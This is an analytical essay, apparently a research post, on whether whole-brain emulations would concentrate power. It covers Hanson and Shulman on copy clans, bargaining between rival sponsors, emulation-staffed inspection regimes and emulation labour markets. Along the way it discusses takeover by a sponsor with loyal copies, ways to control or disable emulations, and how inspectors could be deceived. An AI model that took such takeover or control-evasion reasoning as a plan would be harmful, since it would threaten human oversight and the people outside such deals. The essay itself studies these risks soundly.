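Hanson (2011), in *Shulman On Superorgs*, considers this picture too simple. He observes that evolution and human organisations often produce close agreement on a small scale but much less on a large one. The parts of a brain agree more than the members of a family do, and people in a firm agree more than people in a nation. Even if sharing values more widely were advantageous, groups with shared values might grow only somewhat larger than they are now and remain far too small to include the whole world.

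This pattern comes from groups of people who are not copies of each other. Nearly all the cells in a human body carry the same genes, and tens of trillions of them cooperate so closely that many die when signaled to, for the good of the rest. This is better evidence for Shulman's view than anything in the history of firms or nations, though cells, unlike copies of a person, don't form opinions about their work.

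Hanson also doubts that shared values produce coordinated action, because people with exactly the same values can still coordinate badly. A hundred copies of one engineer may all want to save a failing power station, but if they all run to the same valve, the station fails. They need someone to assign the valves, as any other crew would. Copies may even coordinate worse than strangers, because each has the same first idea.

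He also objects that values may be bound up with everything else a mind learns. He suspects Shulman of treating them as a small, separate file that a large group could share at almost no cost. If they are bound up with the rest of the mind, copies' values could change as they adapt to different jobs, and finding and correcting the changes might be expensive. Shulman's resets avoid part of this problem because the operator replaces the whole mind and doesn't have to find the values in it. But replacing the whole mind also erases much of the skill the copy has gained. If operators could restore an emulation's old values and leave its new knowledge alone, r would be close to zero and Shulman would have a much stronger case.

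A group that relied on brief copies of one central mind would also learn less. Suppose one copy spends ten years designing chips and another ten years in court. Hanson sees no easy way to combine them into one mind that can do both. A copy with five years of each may be the clan's best all-rounder, but it would be worse at each job than the specialist. A rival group that let its copies specialise for decades would have better designers and lawyers, though it would know less about what they wanted.

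He is less persuasive about loyalty tests. He says evolution has long shaped human minds to fit into strongly loyal teams, so making them even more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. But our ancestors never adapted to life among thousands of copies of themselves. They evolved to be wary of giving up everything for a team because the other members carried mostly different genes and might cheat. A clan of copies could perhaps relax that caution without making anyone slower or less intelligent. Nobody knows whether this would work, but mass trials could test it.

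Hanson thinks emulations could get most of the gains Shulman describes more easily through property rights, contracts and trade. Farmers have long known they might starve if they couldn't get enough food from their land, and they managed without merging into a superorganism. Emulations could even agree on the terms of a copy's life before making it, including how much money it starts with and that it ends when it can no longer pay for its hardware. They would need property rights anyway to stop other clans from robbing or enslaving them, and could easily apply the same rules within the clan.

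This reply is strong for ordinary business, but a contract depends on someone to enforce it, and two conspirators can't sue each other over a failed coup. Shulman had claimed the advantage for cases like this, where the law can't help, and he names political action as one of them. The police and the army enforce contracts, so a ruler needs more than a contract to know whether they will obey him.

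Hanson later said he expects that in many kinds of work, all the workers will be copies of one intensively trained emulation. He grants that shared values would come more easily to such workers, who "can coordinate a bit better because of that fact", but he sees no particular reason why this should lead to much more coordination on larger scales. However, these kinds of work could include policing and soldiering. If training one police officer and copying her a million times costs less than training many officers, a country could end up with a uniform police force for that reason alone. Whoever commanded it would gain much of what Shulman describes, even without a world-spanning superorganism.

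*The Age of Em*, published five years later, gives clans a larger role. Hanson expects emulations to trust their clans more than people now trust their families or identical twins, and clans to act together in politics, finance and labour negotiations. Firms and cities would need strong rules against clan nepotism. But he thinks newly copied teams would quickly develop their own cultures, and most emulations would put more effort into identifying with their job and team than with their clan.

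### Merging minds

Hanson's point about specialists assumes that copies can't pool what they have learned. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) suggest that they might, if enough connections were added between two brains for each to gain access to what the other knows. This would be the reverse of cutting the 200 to 250 million nerve fibres that join the two halves of a human brain, a surgery that they say leaves two minds in one head. Joining living brains would probably take at least millions of connections, while existing implants provide only hundreds. Between emulations on the same computer, linking a neuron in one brain to a neuron in the other might be no different from linking two neurons in the same brain.

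Once connected, each side would still have to learn what the other's signals mean. For a brain and an artificial extension of it, Sotala and Valpola expect this to take at least days, and more likely months or years. After that, an economist merged with a physicist could notice a link between their subjects that neither would have known to ask about. Merging could also stop members of a group from leaving the work to others, since they would no longer have separate goals to save their effort for.

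Copies of one person would have an advantage in joining their minds. Sotala (2009) argues in *Individualistic upload societies realistic?* that because copies are so alike, a method that joined two of them would soon work for all of them, and that they could trust each other as much as they trust themselves. Joining should be easiest just after copying, when every neuron in one copy has an exact counterpart in the other, but it would also be least useful then because both would know the same things.

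Merged minds might be less stable than reset ones. Sotala and Valpola imagine two communists who merge to promote communism, study it further, and find that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. They also warn that merging could produce new preferences that neither side could have predicted. A milder option is to copy across memories and skills without the attached desires, but that would work only if the two can be separated, which Hanson doubts. An enemy could also send in a mind with a hidden flaw. A stolen and altered copy would make an excellent saboteur because it would look like any other member of the group.

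The first sponsor probably couldn't merge anyone. Hanson's book assumes that people understand brains too poorly to make more than small adjustments to them. Sotala and Valpola answer such technical worries by citing Shulman, who describes willing copies that could take part in endless experiments and accept deletion when these failed. Merging is therefore more likely to strengthen an existing superorganism than to create one.

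### What evidence would decide it

Nobody has an emulation to test, but an operator who had one could put copies of one person into different jobs and occasionally offer each a choice between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for another copy. If most still chose the other copy after ten years, that would support Shulman. If most chose themselves within a month, Hanson would look right about how quickly values diverge. A harder test would be to ask copies to accept deletion, but the operator would have to convince them that the offer was real.

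The productivity lost in a reset is easier to measure. The operator could replace an experienced copy with a fresh one, give it the notes, and time how long it takes to do the job equally well. That time will surely differ between jobs. If guards and inspectors catch up in an hour but researchers and political advisers need a year, a ruler could keep the police identical through frequent resets and still depend on a few long-lived advisers whose loyalty nobody could guarantee.

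The operator could test whether shared values help people work together by giving the same large project to a hundred copies of one person and to a hundred equally able strangers, and letting each group organise itself. Shulman's argument suggests the copies should waste less time on bargaining and mutual suspicion, but Hanson's suggests they would still need managers. The copies might also all overlook the same mistake.

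Value drift takes the longest to measure. If the first emulations run no faster than people, finding out whether copies stay loyal for ten years will take ten years. A sponsor racing for power would have to decide how far to trust its copies after watching them for a few months.

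## Would rival power seekers fight or make a deal?

If two rival sponsors want power and neither is sure of winning, they could agree to divide it instead of racing each other, and so avoid the losses of a fight. Sponsors clever enough to plan a takeover could presumably negotiate such a deal.

### What both sides lose by fighting

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon starts from the fact that even the winner of a war loses something by fighting. Both sides would have done better to agree on the same outcome without fighting. Explaining a war between rational opponents therefore requires explaining why they couldn't agree.

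Suppose two sponsors want a prize worth 100, such as control of a country. Each has an even chance of winning a fight, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whatever the outcome. A fight is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each side, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than 40.

More generally, suppose the prize is worth V, the first side wins with probability p, and fighting does damage worth a to the first side and b to the second. The first side will accept any share above pV − a, and the second will let it have any share below pV + b. The gap is a + b, the total damage from fighting. A side with better odds can demand a larger share, but there is still a range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting.

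The losses from fighting in this formula are relative to how much each side wants the prize. Someone who would give almost anything to rule will see a ruined economy as a small loss, so the range of acceptable deals is narrowest between the people who want power most.

Fearon also assumes that neither side likes gambling. He thinks few leaders do, since a compulsive gambler would eventually lose the state, though he names Hitler as a possible exception. People who attempt coups may also be exceptions.

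Rivals may also struggle to divide the prize, since two people can't both be president. Fearon replies that they can usually pay each other, trade concessions on other matters, take turns or draw lots. Mafia dons, for example, seem to have used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) goes further and argues that a deal better than war exists even for rivals who like taking risks and for prizes that nobody can divide. In its example, tossing a coin for the whole prize is worth 50 to each side, while a fight with the same odds is worth 40. But whoever loses the toss still has an army and may use it.

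### When one side is about to get stronger

Promises are hardest to rely on when the odds are changing. Suppose two sponsors are competing for a prize worth 100, and each loses 10 if they fight. One of them, the leader, has an emulation and expects its chance of winning to rise from 50 percent to 90. A fight will then be worth 80 to the leader, so it will accept no less than 80, which leaves its rival at most 20. The rival can expect 40 by fighting now. The leader would promise it 45 to prevent that, but would have no reason to keep the promise later. So they fight, although both would prefer a split of 55 to 45.

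The weakening side in this example fights because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later. As Fearon points out, it doesn't have to expect an attack. Neither side is misinformed or unusually aggressive.

Powell shows that bargaining breaks down when what one side could get by fighting shifts by more than the two sides together save by not fighting. In the example, what the leader could get by fighting rises by 40, but peace saves only 20. If the leader's odds of winning had risen to just 70 percent, the shift would have been 20 and the rival would have had no reason to attack. A more destructive war also makes a deal easier, as the table shows for a leader whose odds will rise from 50 to 90 percent.

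| Cost of fighting to each side | Value to the rival of fighting now | Most the leader will leave it later | Rival's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 15 | Fight |
| 10 | 40 | 20 | Fight |
| 20 | 30 | 30 | Either |
| 30 | 20 | 40 | Wait |

The leader might try to buy off its rival before the odds change. Suppose the prize is an income of 100 a year, and a fight would be worth 40 a year to each side. The leader could offer the rival all 100 in the first year and 20 a year after that. Over N years, the rival would get 80 + 20N by accepting and 40N by fighting, so it should fight if it cares about more than the next four years. If the odds change after a month instead of a year, the leader has only one month's income to give away, and the rival should fight if it cares about more than the next four months.

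Emulations could change the odds this quickly only if they made their sponsor grow very fast. Suppose the odds depend only on relative size, so that a side nine times as large as its rival wins 90 percent of the time. A leader that doubles monthly, as in Hanson's forecast, while its rival doesn't grow would reach 70 percent in about five weeks and 90 percent in a little over three months. But if AI already lets everyone grow and emulations give the leader a relative gain of only 7 percent, as in the earlier example, its odds rise from 50 to about 52 percent, a change the rival can easily accept.

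An advantage to striking first causes a similar problem. If whoever attacks first wins 65 percent of the time, attacking is worth 55. Each side then needs at least 55 from a deal to leave the other alone, but they have only 100 to share. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. People often cooperate because they expect to deal with each other again, but that doesn't help here because the victim won't survive to retaliate.

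In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom writes that technology could destabilise civilisation by, for example, creating weapons that give a decisive advantage to whoever strikes first. Emulations might be vulnerable to such an attack, since a hacker who broke into a data centre could delete the running copies and any connected archives within minutes. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. European leaders believed strongly in attacking first in July 1914, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks such advantages mostly narrow the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes the other causes of war more dangerous. Storing archives offline would widen that range again.

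### What the leader could hand over

Fearon's remedy is for the side that is growing stronger to give away some of its new strength. In the old European balance of power, a state that gained territory often let its neighbours gain some too, so that they had less reason to attack it. The leader could give its rival the emulation software. It would still have its own copy, and it couldn't take back the rival's as long as the rival kept it somewhere safe. The leader could also stay ahead. If the chance of winning a fight depends on relative size, the leader could remain more than twice as large as its rival without its chance going above 70 percent.

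By contrast, a promise to delete the software would be almost worthless, because nobody can prove that they haven't kept a copy.

Handing over software is risky in a different way. Powell describes a model by Fearon in which two states bargain over land that also makes its owner stronger. They never fight if each small piece of land changes the odds of winning only slightly, but they may fight if one piece, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds a lot. A working emulation is more like the mountain pass. Suppose the leader is a small company and its rival is a state with a hundred times as many computers. Once the state has the software, it no longer needs the company. The company could offer to run emulations for the state on its own machines, but then the state would again be relying on a promise.

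Finland faced this problem in 1939, when Stalin demanded some tiny islands that he seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and this led to a war that Fearon thinks both sides wanted to avoid. Rulers take a similar risk when they share power with allies, who can then use it against them. Paine calls this the "threat-enhancing effect". For centuries, for example, the medieval kings of France were weaker than their most powerful dukes.

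### Secrets and bluffs

Even if the odds of winning aren't changing, rivals may disagree about them. In the example, no split will satisfy both sides if each thinks its chance of winning is above 60 percent. Two sponsors with secret projects could easily be that confident, because an outsider can't tell how many emulations a data centre is running, how fast they are, or whether it is running ordinary AI instead.

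Fearon gives two reasons why it might not work for the sponsors to tell each other what they have. Each can get a better deal by seeming stronger than it is, and proving that it has an advantage may destroy that advantage. For example, a sponsor whose emulations had found a way into its rival's network could hardly prove this without prompting the rival to block it.

Suppose the odds are even again and the leader makes a final demand without knowing whether a fight would cost its rival 10 or 30. The rival will accept a demand of up to 60 if its cost is 10, and up to 80 if its cost is 30. The leader can safely demand 60, but if it thinks the higher cost is more likely than not, it does better on average by demanding 80 and risking a war. The rival could say that a fight would cost it only 10, but it would say so even if the cost were 30. Fearon proves for a similar model that letting the rival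 talk first changes neither the leader's demand nor the risk of war.

But more information doesn't always make a deal more likely. Powell points out that Britain made concessions to Germany in the 1930s while it was unsure what Hitler wanted, then went to war once it was more certain. A sponsor might likewise bargain with a rival it took for an ambitious businessman, but prefer to fight once it learned that he meant to rule the world.

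*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Bargaining theory can identify when a deal would be fragile, but it can't predict whether two particular sponsors would fight.

### Inspection by copies

A deal is more likely to last if each side can catch the other cheating. States are often reluctant to let in foreign inspectors, because an inspector can also be a spy. Shulman suggests a solution that is possible only with emulations. He imagines two states that distrust each other, each with a government made up of copies from its own superorganism. They would set up joint inspection teams with copies from both sides, on these terms:

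- The team runs inside a program that protects its members from tampering. The program is open source, so both sides can read the code.
- All the members can examine the cameras and other sensors that feed information to the team.
- Each member has an independent way to alert the outside world, so neither side can keep a violation quiet by winning over its own inspectors.
- Messages to the outside are short and public, which makes it hard to hide secrets in them.
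- The team regularly returns to its saved states and forgets what it has seen.

Together, these rules would let a state open its most sensitive laboratories to the other side's inspectors without revealing much of what is in them. A spy who hid one bit in a message every day would smuggle out only 365 bits in a year, or about 45 characters of ordinary text.

The plan depends heavily on trusted hardware. Reading open-source code doesn't prove that a particular machine is running it. If the host state controls the inspectors' computer, it could show them a harmless data centre that doesn't exist, pause them while it cheats, or secretly copy one of them and question the copy. To rule this out, both sides would have to trust every chip, camera and cable. They could perhaps watch the equipment being made and seal it so that any interference would show. Human guards from both sides could then watch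 the seals, but the guards would remember anything secret they saw.

The plan also needs both sides to have emulations. While only the leader has one, its rival has no copies to send as inspectors, and the odds may be changing fastest during this period. The leader could offer to scan an inspector of the rival's choice, but the rival would then have to trust the leader's scanner and software. Until both sides had emulations, humans would have to do the inspecting. They could at least look for large data centres, which are hard to hide because they use so much electricity.

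Finally, detecting a violation helps only if the other side can still respond. If the leader broke the treaty and doubled in size every month, its rival would have only about five weeks to discover the violation and act.

If inspection did work, it could also prevent wars by letting both sides spend less on defence. Powell notes that states may prefer fighting to an endless and expensive peace. Suppose each side gets 50 in peace but must spend 15 on defence to keep it, while a fight that settled the matter for good would be worth 40. Peace is then worth only 35, so each side would do better by fighting.

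### A singleton formed by treaty

Shulman thinks many superorganisms could join the same inspection system, which would eventually turn them into a singleton. They would have a reason to join even if none of them feared war. If small gains in productivity decide who survives, competition could push them all to alter their own minds in ways that risk insanity or a change of values, but a treaty would let them all refuse.

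A singleton formed like this would be very different from a world empire. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) counts both a world dictatorship and a democratic world republic as singletons. Even a moral code that required its followers to favour one another might qualify, if enough people adopted it and could enforce it. Bostrom thinks some kind of singleton will probably form eventually, and notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars.

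A body with authority over both sponsors could solve the commitment problem by forcing the leader to keep its promise. In the example, both sides should be willing to create such a body while the odds are even, since a fight is worth only 40 to each. But this works only if the rival learns of the leader's emulation in time to threaten a fight, because a leader that can keep its project secret until its odds reach 90 percent has no reason to agree to such a body.

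The treaty would also have to cover later inventions. According to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), even if several powers share the world after one technological transition, a second could give one of them a decisive advantage. A treaty that covered only the first generation of emulations might leave its members with the same problem a few years later.

Bostrom sees a bad singleton as a major danger. When an ordinary state becomes oppressive or stagnates, its people may be able to leave, other states can invade or overtake it, and reformers can point to better-run countries. None of this is possible if the whole world has one government, and new surveillance methods might let it last forever.

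### Two historical comparisons

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. This reverses the earlier example, because the side with the advantage was about to lose it. If the leading side's odds of winning will fall from 90 percent to 50, it can get 80 by fighting now but at most 60 from a later deal, so it should attack. The two countries failed to agree on international control of atomic weapons, but the United States still didn't attack. This is some evidence that a government with a large but temporary lead won't necessarily use it to dominate everyone else.

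The American atomic monopoly is weak evidence about emulations, though. An atomic bomb can't design better bombs, run a factory or police a conquered city, so the American lead didn't grow by itself during the four years of monopoly. The Soviet Union also had a huge army in Europe. And the decision whether to fight belonged to an elected government whose citizens had just been through a world war, whereas a founder in control of a data centre might have to persuade only a few employees.

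Dictators and their allies are a closer comparison for a sponsor that shares power with its operator or with the state. Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* models a dictator who can use his position to gain power at his allies' expense, while they try to deter him by threatening a coup. The paper distinguishes contested dictatorships, where the allies can still credibly threaten a coup, from established ones, where the dictator has become too strong for them to do so.

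Many dictators also accept institutions that limit their power. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that such institutions, including parties, parliaments and ruling councils, make dictatorships more stable. An ally with a seat on the council can presumably tell more easily if the dictator is trying to take more than his share. The outcomes described in Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) range from Saddam Hussein's decades of personal rule in Iraq to China, where Svolik described changes of leadership at the time as regular and institutionalised.

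So ambitious people can share power for a long time even with nobody above them to enforce the deal. But the threat of a coup, which helps hold such a deal together, depends on soldiers and officials who will follow the plotters. If the ruler could replace those people with loyal copies, his allies would need another threat, such as control of the power supply or of a data centre he depended on. They would also have less time to use it, because a ruler whose strength doubled monthly could become too strong for them between one council meeting and the next. Nor could they count on waiting for him to die, as a human dictator's allies can, because an emulation need not age.

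### People outside the deal

In Fearon's model, what each side can get from a deal depends on what it could win by fighting, so two sponsors who divide a prize of 100 don't have to leave anything for people who can't threaten them. A deal would still be better for those people than a war, which might kill many of them. But rivals sometimes compete for public support by offering people rights or money, and a deal would give them less reason to do so.

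According to Svolik, dictators have to control the population as well as share power with their allies. Ordinary people have some influence over a ruler who needs their work, taxes or military service. Two sponsors with enough emulations and robots might need none of these. Once they stopped guarding against each other, they could also use more of their copies to watch everyone else.

A wider agreement would be fairer, but it would probably have to come early. Bostrom suggests that a singleton agreed in advance could share the benefits more equally than one created by whoever gained a decisive advantage. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes power-sharing agreements among the solutions that are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. Bostrom's "common good principle", quoted in *Superintelligence 28*, a post from an online reading group on his book, holds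 that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Rival sponsors could adopt the same principle for emulations, but outsiders would still need some way to hold them to it.

Another discussion in the same reading group, *Superintelligence 18*, shows how hard that would be. One participant proposed a law, enforced by a central power, that would treat all the copies of one person as a single citizen with a fixed number of votes and a guaranteed income, so that nobody could win elections by copying themselves. Another replied that any system becomes feasible once you assume a monopoly on power able to enforce it, and that asking where the monopoly comes from leads back to a singleton. An authority strong enough to protect outsiders from the sponsors could also take away the outsiders' votes and income.

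The prospect of a deal is therefore a good reason to worry less about emulations leading to war, at least if rivals can watch each other and neither is about to pull far ahead. It is a much weaker reason to worry less about a few people ruling everyone else, because two sponsors who peacefully divided a country between them would still be taking it from everyone else who lives there.

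## Would a market in emulations spread power or concentrate it?

Two sponsors can divide a country between them only while nobody else has emulations. Hanson described what he thinks would happen if many people had them, first in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and then in much more detail in *The Age of Em* (2016). In the later book, trillions of emulations run on computers packed into a few city-states. Clans, firms and cities compete, and no single government rules them all. Everyone who lends, saves or rents relies on the same courts and banks, so everyone has a reason to uphold property rights.

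Humans can't compete for most jobs in this world. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (Hanson, 2016), many live outside the cities in "comfortable retirement" on investments that grow as fast as the economy. But Hanson warns that once robots of any kind do nearly all the work, humans without assets, insurance or charity could starve.

### How copying drives wages down

Suppose the contract lawyer from Hanson's 1994 paper earns 50 an hour, and the hardware she runs on costs 1 an hour. A copy of her would earn 49 an hour more than it cost to run, so a lender would buy it a computer and take repayment out of its fees. To agree to being copied, the lawyer would only have to think that the copy's life would be worth living after it had paid its debts.

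Each new copy pushes legal fees down. Copying stops when fees reach the lowest wage at which some capable lawyer will still agree to be copied. If one would accept 2, the wage settles near 2, and lawyers who hold out for 10 get no work. Hanson thinks a few willing lawyers would be enough to drive the wage this low, provided they couldn't agree to keep fees high.

The number of copies this takes depends on how much more legal work people buy as it gets cheaper. If demand rises by 1 percent whenever the price falls by 1 percent, bringing the wage from 50 down to 1 takes about 50 times as many lawyers, and clients spend the same total as before. If demand rises by 2 percent, it takes about 2,500 times as many lawyers, and total spending grows fiftyfold. Total wages can therefore rise even as each worker's wage falls sharply. Hanson expects wages to make up a larger share of world income than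 they do now, but workers would spend most of their earnings on hardware.

Wages wouldn't fall everywhere at once, because emulations would need time to learn most jobs from colleagues. Early emulations also might not have good bodies, so Hanson expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers. If a trade still paid well and no emulation knew it, investors would lend a copy the money to learn it.

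All this assumes that no AI can do the lawyer's job for less than 1. Hanson thinks robots that outperform emulations at nearly every job could end the age of emulations. Such robots may well arrive before that age begins.

### Who keeps the difference?

Before any copying, the lawyer earns 50, of which 49 is profit. Who gets that profit depends on what is scarce.

| What is scarce | Who keeps most of the 49 |
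|---|---|
| Scans of people who can do the job | Whoever controls the scans |
| Computers | Hardware owners, who can raise the rent until it approaches 50 |
| Trained copies | Whoever paid for the training |
| None of these | Clients, who now pay about 1 for what used to cost 50 |

The lawyer herself gets a large share only if she owns one of the scarce things. Shulman came to a similar conclusion in "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", one of the 2008 posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. He expected most of the wealth to go to people who invested in scanning, training and hardware, and he expected emulations without capital to live near subsistence.

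Someone who controlled the only suitable scan would charge more than the running cost. The most profitable price is c × ε/(ε − 1), where c is the running cost and ε is the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1 percent. If c is 1 and ε is 2, the best price is 2, and half of all revenue is profit. If ε is 1.25, the best price is 5. But competition from scans of other equally good lawyers would soon eliminate this profit.

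But competition wouldn't remove an advantage in skill. Suppose the best lawyer gets 20 percent more done than the second best on the same computer. If competition drives the second best's pay down to 1 an hour, the best can still earn 1.2. Whoever controls her scan keeps the extra 0.2 from each copy, or 200 million an hour from a billion copies, and could win nearly all the business by cutting her price slightly. A human lawyer who is 20 percent better can take only as many clients as she has time for, but copies of an emulated lawyer could take nearly the whole market, even if competition is fierce.

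That scan does not have to come from the most able person alive. If scanning is very expensive compared with copying, or if computers are already cheap enough to run the first emulations very fast, the earliest ones could gain experience that later ones never match. Hanson wrote in 1994 that billions of copies of "the first few dozen uploads" might then fill almost every kind of job. He concluded that anyone who cares about equality should want uploading to come sooner, because computers get cheaper while politicians delay it, and cheaper computers increase this early advantage.

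### Numbers, wealth and rank

By 2016, Hanson expected most emulations to be copies of fewer than a thousand people, or at most about one in eight million of those now alive. If a trillion emulations were divided into a thousand clans, each made up of copies of one person, the average clan would have a billion members, more than the population of any country today except India and China. He compares the people copied to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. He expects the largest clans to know each other well and discriminate against smaller ones.

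A huge clan can still be poor. If each of its billion members had savings of $1, the clan would own no more than one human with $1 billion. Hanson expects wages to be more equal than they are today, because almost everyone would earn a little more than the cost of their hardware, but he thinks wealth could become less equal.

*Future Wealth Inequity*, a post on Hanson's blog, helps explain why wealth could be more concentrated among emulations. Today, among large firms, about half as many reach twice a given size. Personal fortunes are somewhat more equal, with about 38 percent as many people reaching twice a given level of wealth. One reason is that people's lifespans vary less than firms' do. People also tend to spend more as they get richer, and their children often have different spending habits. These limits would be weaker for emulations, which need not die and whose copies start with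 the same habits.

The richest 1 percent would own about 27 percent of all wealth if the pattern for personal fortunes held across the whole population, and about two-thirds if fortunes became nearly as unequal as firm sizes.

Rank would depend on speed as well as wealth. Running eight times as fast costs about eight times as much, and Hanson expects emulations to settle at a few standard speeds, each about eight times faster than the next, which would become social classes. A ruler running eight times as fast as her subjects would have eight days to think for every day they had. Even wealthy humans would be the slowest people in politics.

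Political power would probably be spread more widely than in a takeover by one sponsor, but not very widely. Hanson expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate the politics of firms and cities and spend heavily on lobbying, and he expects cities to try to limit these coalitions. He expects larger cities to fight fewer small wars but more big ones. In his version, a few hundred clans and a handful of cities could make most of the decisions for trillions of people. Shulman's superorganisms would concentrate power further if they outcompete looser clans.

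### Hughes and Hanson on redistribution

In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), the bioethicist James Hughes called the future described in Hanson's 1994 paper a "dismal, elitist utopia". The two then argued about it by email, and the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published the exchange (Hanson and Hughes 2006).

Hughes doubted that most people would believe they would share in the gains. He owned mutual funds, but still felt that "unaccountable elites" controlled his political institutions, and he expected emulations to make inequality more extreme and harder to correct. He wanted a guaranteed basic income, limits on copying and working hours, and action to slow the transition. One proposal would require emulations to spend at least 30 percent of their computing time on themselves.

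Hanson replied that he had never predicted a ruling elite. He said that economists usually begin with a simple model that has little regulation, and that he had been describing one, not recommending it. He said the model was consistent with either high or low concentration of capital. This is a fair defence of the paper as a forecast of wages, but it leaves open who owns the capital, which largely determines who gains. Hughes said he would welcome a version in which everyone in the world received shares in mutual funds.

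Hanson also asked Hughes whom he wanted to tax and whom to help. People could be human or emulated, rich or poor, and copied many times or only a few, which makes eight groups. In 1994 Hanson had suggested taxing emulations to compensate people who lost out, but he pointed out that, if each copy is counted separately, this would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. Hughes answered that "Rich to Poor will do nicely", whatever the number of copies or the kind of body.

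Giving everyone an equal income could be deadly for humans. If an emulation can live on $1 a year, a figure Hanson uses in the debate, and a human needs $1,000, then an equal payment of $10 would leave every emulation comfortable and every human starving. Shulman warned in 2008 that even ordinary egalitarian redistribution could push humans below subsistence. A government could set a higher minimum for humans, but it would have to persuade a huge majority of emulations to pay for it. Hanson thought humans' higher needs should count, but much less if they had refused to become emulations.

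Enforcing a minimum wage would be hard too. In Hanson's example, hardware costs $1 a year per emulation and the legal wage is $100. An emulation wants to start a business with 10,000 workers. Hiring them legally would cost $1 million a year, but he could secretly run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers, and the copies presumably wouldn't complain. To catch him, the authorities might have to inspect every computer that could run emulations efficiently. They would also have to stop other countries from offering "free wage zones". Hanson concluded that this would require global governance. Hughes agreed and recommended an essay in which Bostrom suggests creating a singleton to guide competition.

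### Would emulations respect other people's property?

Hanson's market protects humans only if emulations let them keep their investments. In 1994 he argued that many groups could seize power by force if they coordinated, but that this seldom happens. Short people don't rise up and kill tall people, partly because they have tall friends and partly because they can't be sure who would be killed next. Revolts are more common among people who live apart from the rest of society, such as slaves and some ethnic minorities. He therefore wanted emulations to live, work, borrow and lend alongside humans, and warned against treating them as property.

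By 2016 Robin Hanson was comparing humans to retirees, whom workers rarely kill for their money. Emulations would retire too, when their minds became inflexible after a subjective century or two, and would slow down to save money. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of *The Age of Em* gives an example in which a year at normal speed costs $100. An emulation with $10 invested at 1 percent would earn ten cents a year, enough to live indefinitely at a thousandth of that speed. Like humans, retired emulations would be slow and dependent on their savings, so both groups would oppose a law that let fast workers take money from slow investors.

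Alexander calls the humans of this world a "doddering Neanderthal aristocracy" and expects some pressure to kill them and take their wealth. Hanson notes in a reply on his blog, *Alexander on Age of Em*, that Alexander accepts nearly all of the book's main claims in his review.

The comparison with retirees is weaker than it sounds, because workers today expect to grow old and many have retired parents, while no emulation expects to become a human. A law could also easily take property from humans but not from retired emulations. Hanson's best reply is that retired emulations might not trust the government to leave their own property alone afterward.

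Shulman's "'Evicting' Brain Emulations" describes a group with a stronger motive to revolt. Millions of copies of a programmer called Alice rent space in one of Google's server farms. A new programming language comes into use, and copies of another programmer, Bob, work in it more cheaply. The Alices can no longer pay their rent and know Google will soon delete them all. Shulman doubts they would go quietly, and thinks they could find allies among the many other emulations who expect the same fate. A fight would depend on numbers, skill and weapons, and legal ownership may not help much. In a comment on Hanson's earlier post, "Emulations Go Foom", Shulman had pointed out that most genocides of the past century involved robbing and murdering a relatively prosperous minority.

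Hanson replied that people in poor societies have often accepted terrible inequality and early death without rebelling. He also listed ways to avoid a revolt. Owners could introduce new workers gradually, house copies with the same skills far apart, and train members of a clan for different jobs so that they wouldn't all become obsolete at once. They could avoid hiring anyone who had rebelled in a simulation, fit hardware with devices to disable it remotely, or have other copies of Alice own the computers and switch her off.

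Shulman thought these methods might work, and that worried him. If owners can make whole lineages accept deletion, a government could use the same controls to build an obedient population and take over the world. Hanson answered that repossessing computers and checking work histories, much as lenders now repossess cars and employers now check job applicants, falls far short of what a totalitarian world government would need. He is right about those two measures, but simulated revolts and remote shutdown seem much closer to what Shulman feared.

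Hanson also mentions a cheaper solution, which is to guarantee the Alices a slow retirement in virtual reality. If they worked at a thousand times human speed, they could retire at human speed for about a thousandth of the cost. They would then have much less reason to fight, and nobody would need special powers to control them. However, Hanson expects societies that rarely suffer revolts even without such guarantees to have a competitive advantage.

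The risk of humans having their wealth seized might be highest early on. Hanson told Caplan, in their Econlib exchange, that humans could own most of the emulation economy for a while. Seizing their wealth would double what everyone else had if humans owned half of the total, but it would make almost no difference to the average emulation if their share later fell to a millionth, although someone living near a rich human might still be tempted.

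Their investments would also have to survive a lot of change, because emulations running at a thousand times human speed would live through 200 subjective years in about ten weeks. Money that Benjamin Franklin left in 1790 paid out 200 years later, as he had instructed, but people who held shares in Russian companies in 1917 lost them in the revolution. Hanson doesn't promise that property would be safe for long. In reply to Caplan's estimate of the risk, he said that his book offered "a reasonable hope" and that he could say little about what would happen after the first year or two.

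### What if emulations can't revolt?

The ability to revolt would make emulations dangerous to property owners, but it might also protect the emulations. In a 2025 exchange on LessWrong, a commenter told Wyeth that people could run private servers full of emulations and secretly do whatever they liked to them. A government could inspect the servers, but the commenter didn't expect it to keep defending people who had no power over it. Democracies are stable partly because their citizens could overthrow the government. Emulations locked in someone's server couldn't, so over time the law would favour whoever could influence the government. The commenter thought humans might lose their rights in the same way if governments had armies of autonomous drones.

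Wyeth found this plausible but thought nobody could predict such a world in that much detail. He hoped well-intentioned people would be among the early emulations and shape that world's culture, laws and technology. Another commenter worried about uploading a ruthless person. Wyeth answered that he imagined more than ten early emulations, and eventually perhaps everyone, so the rest could band together and enforce norms as people do now.

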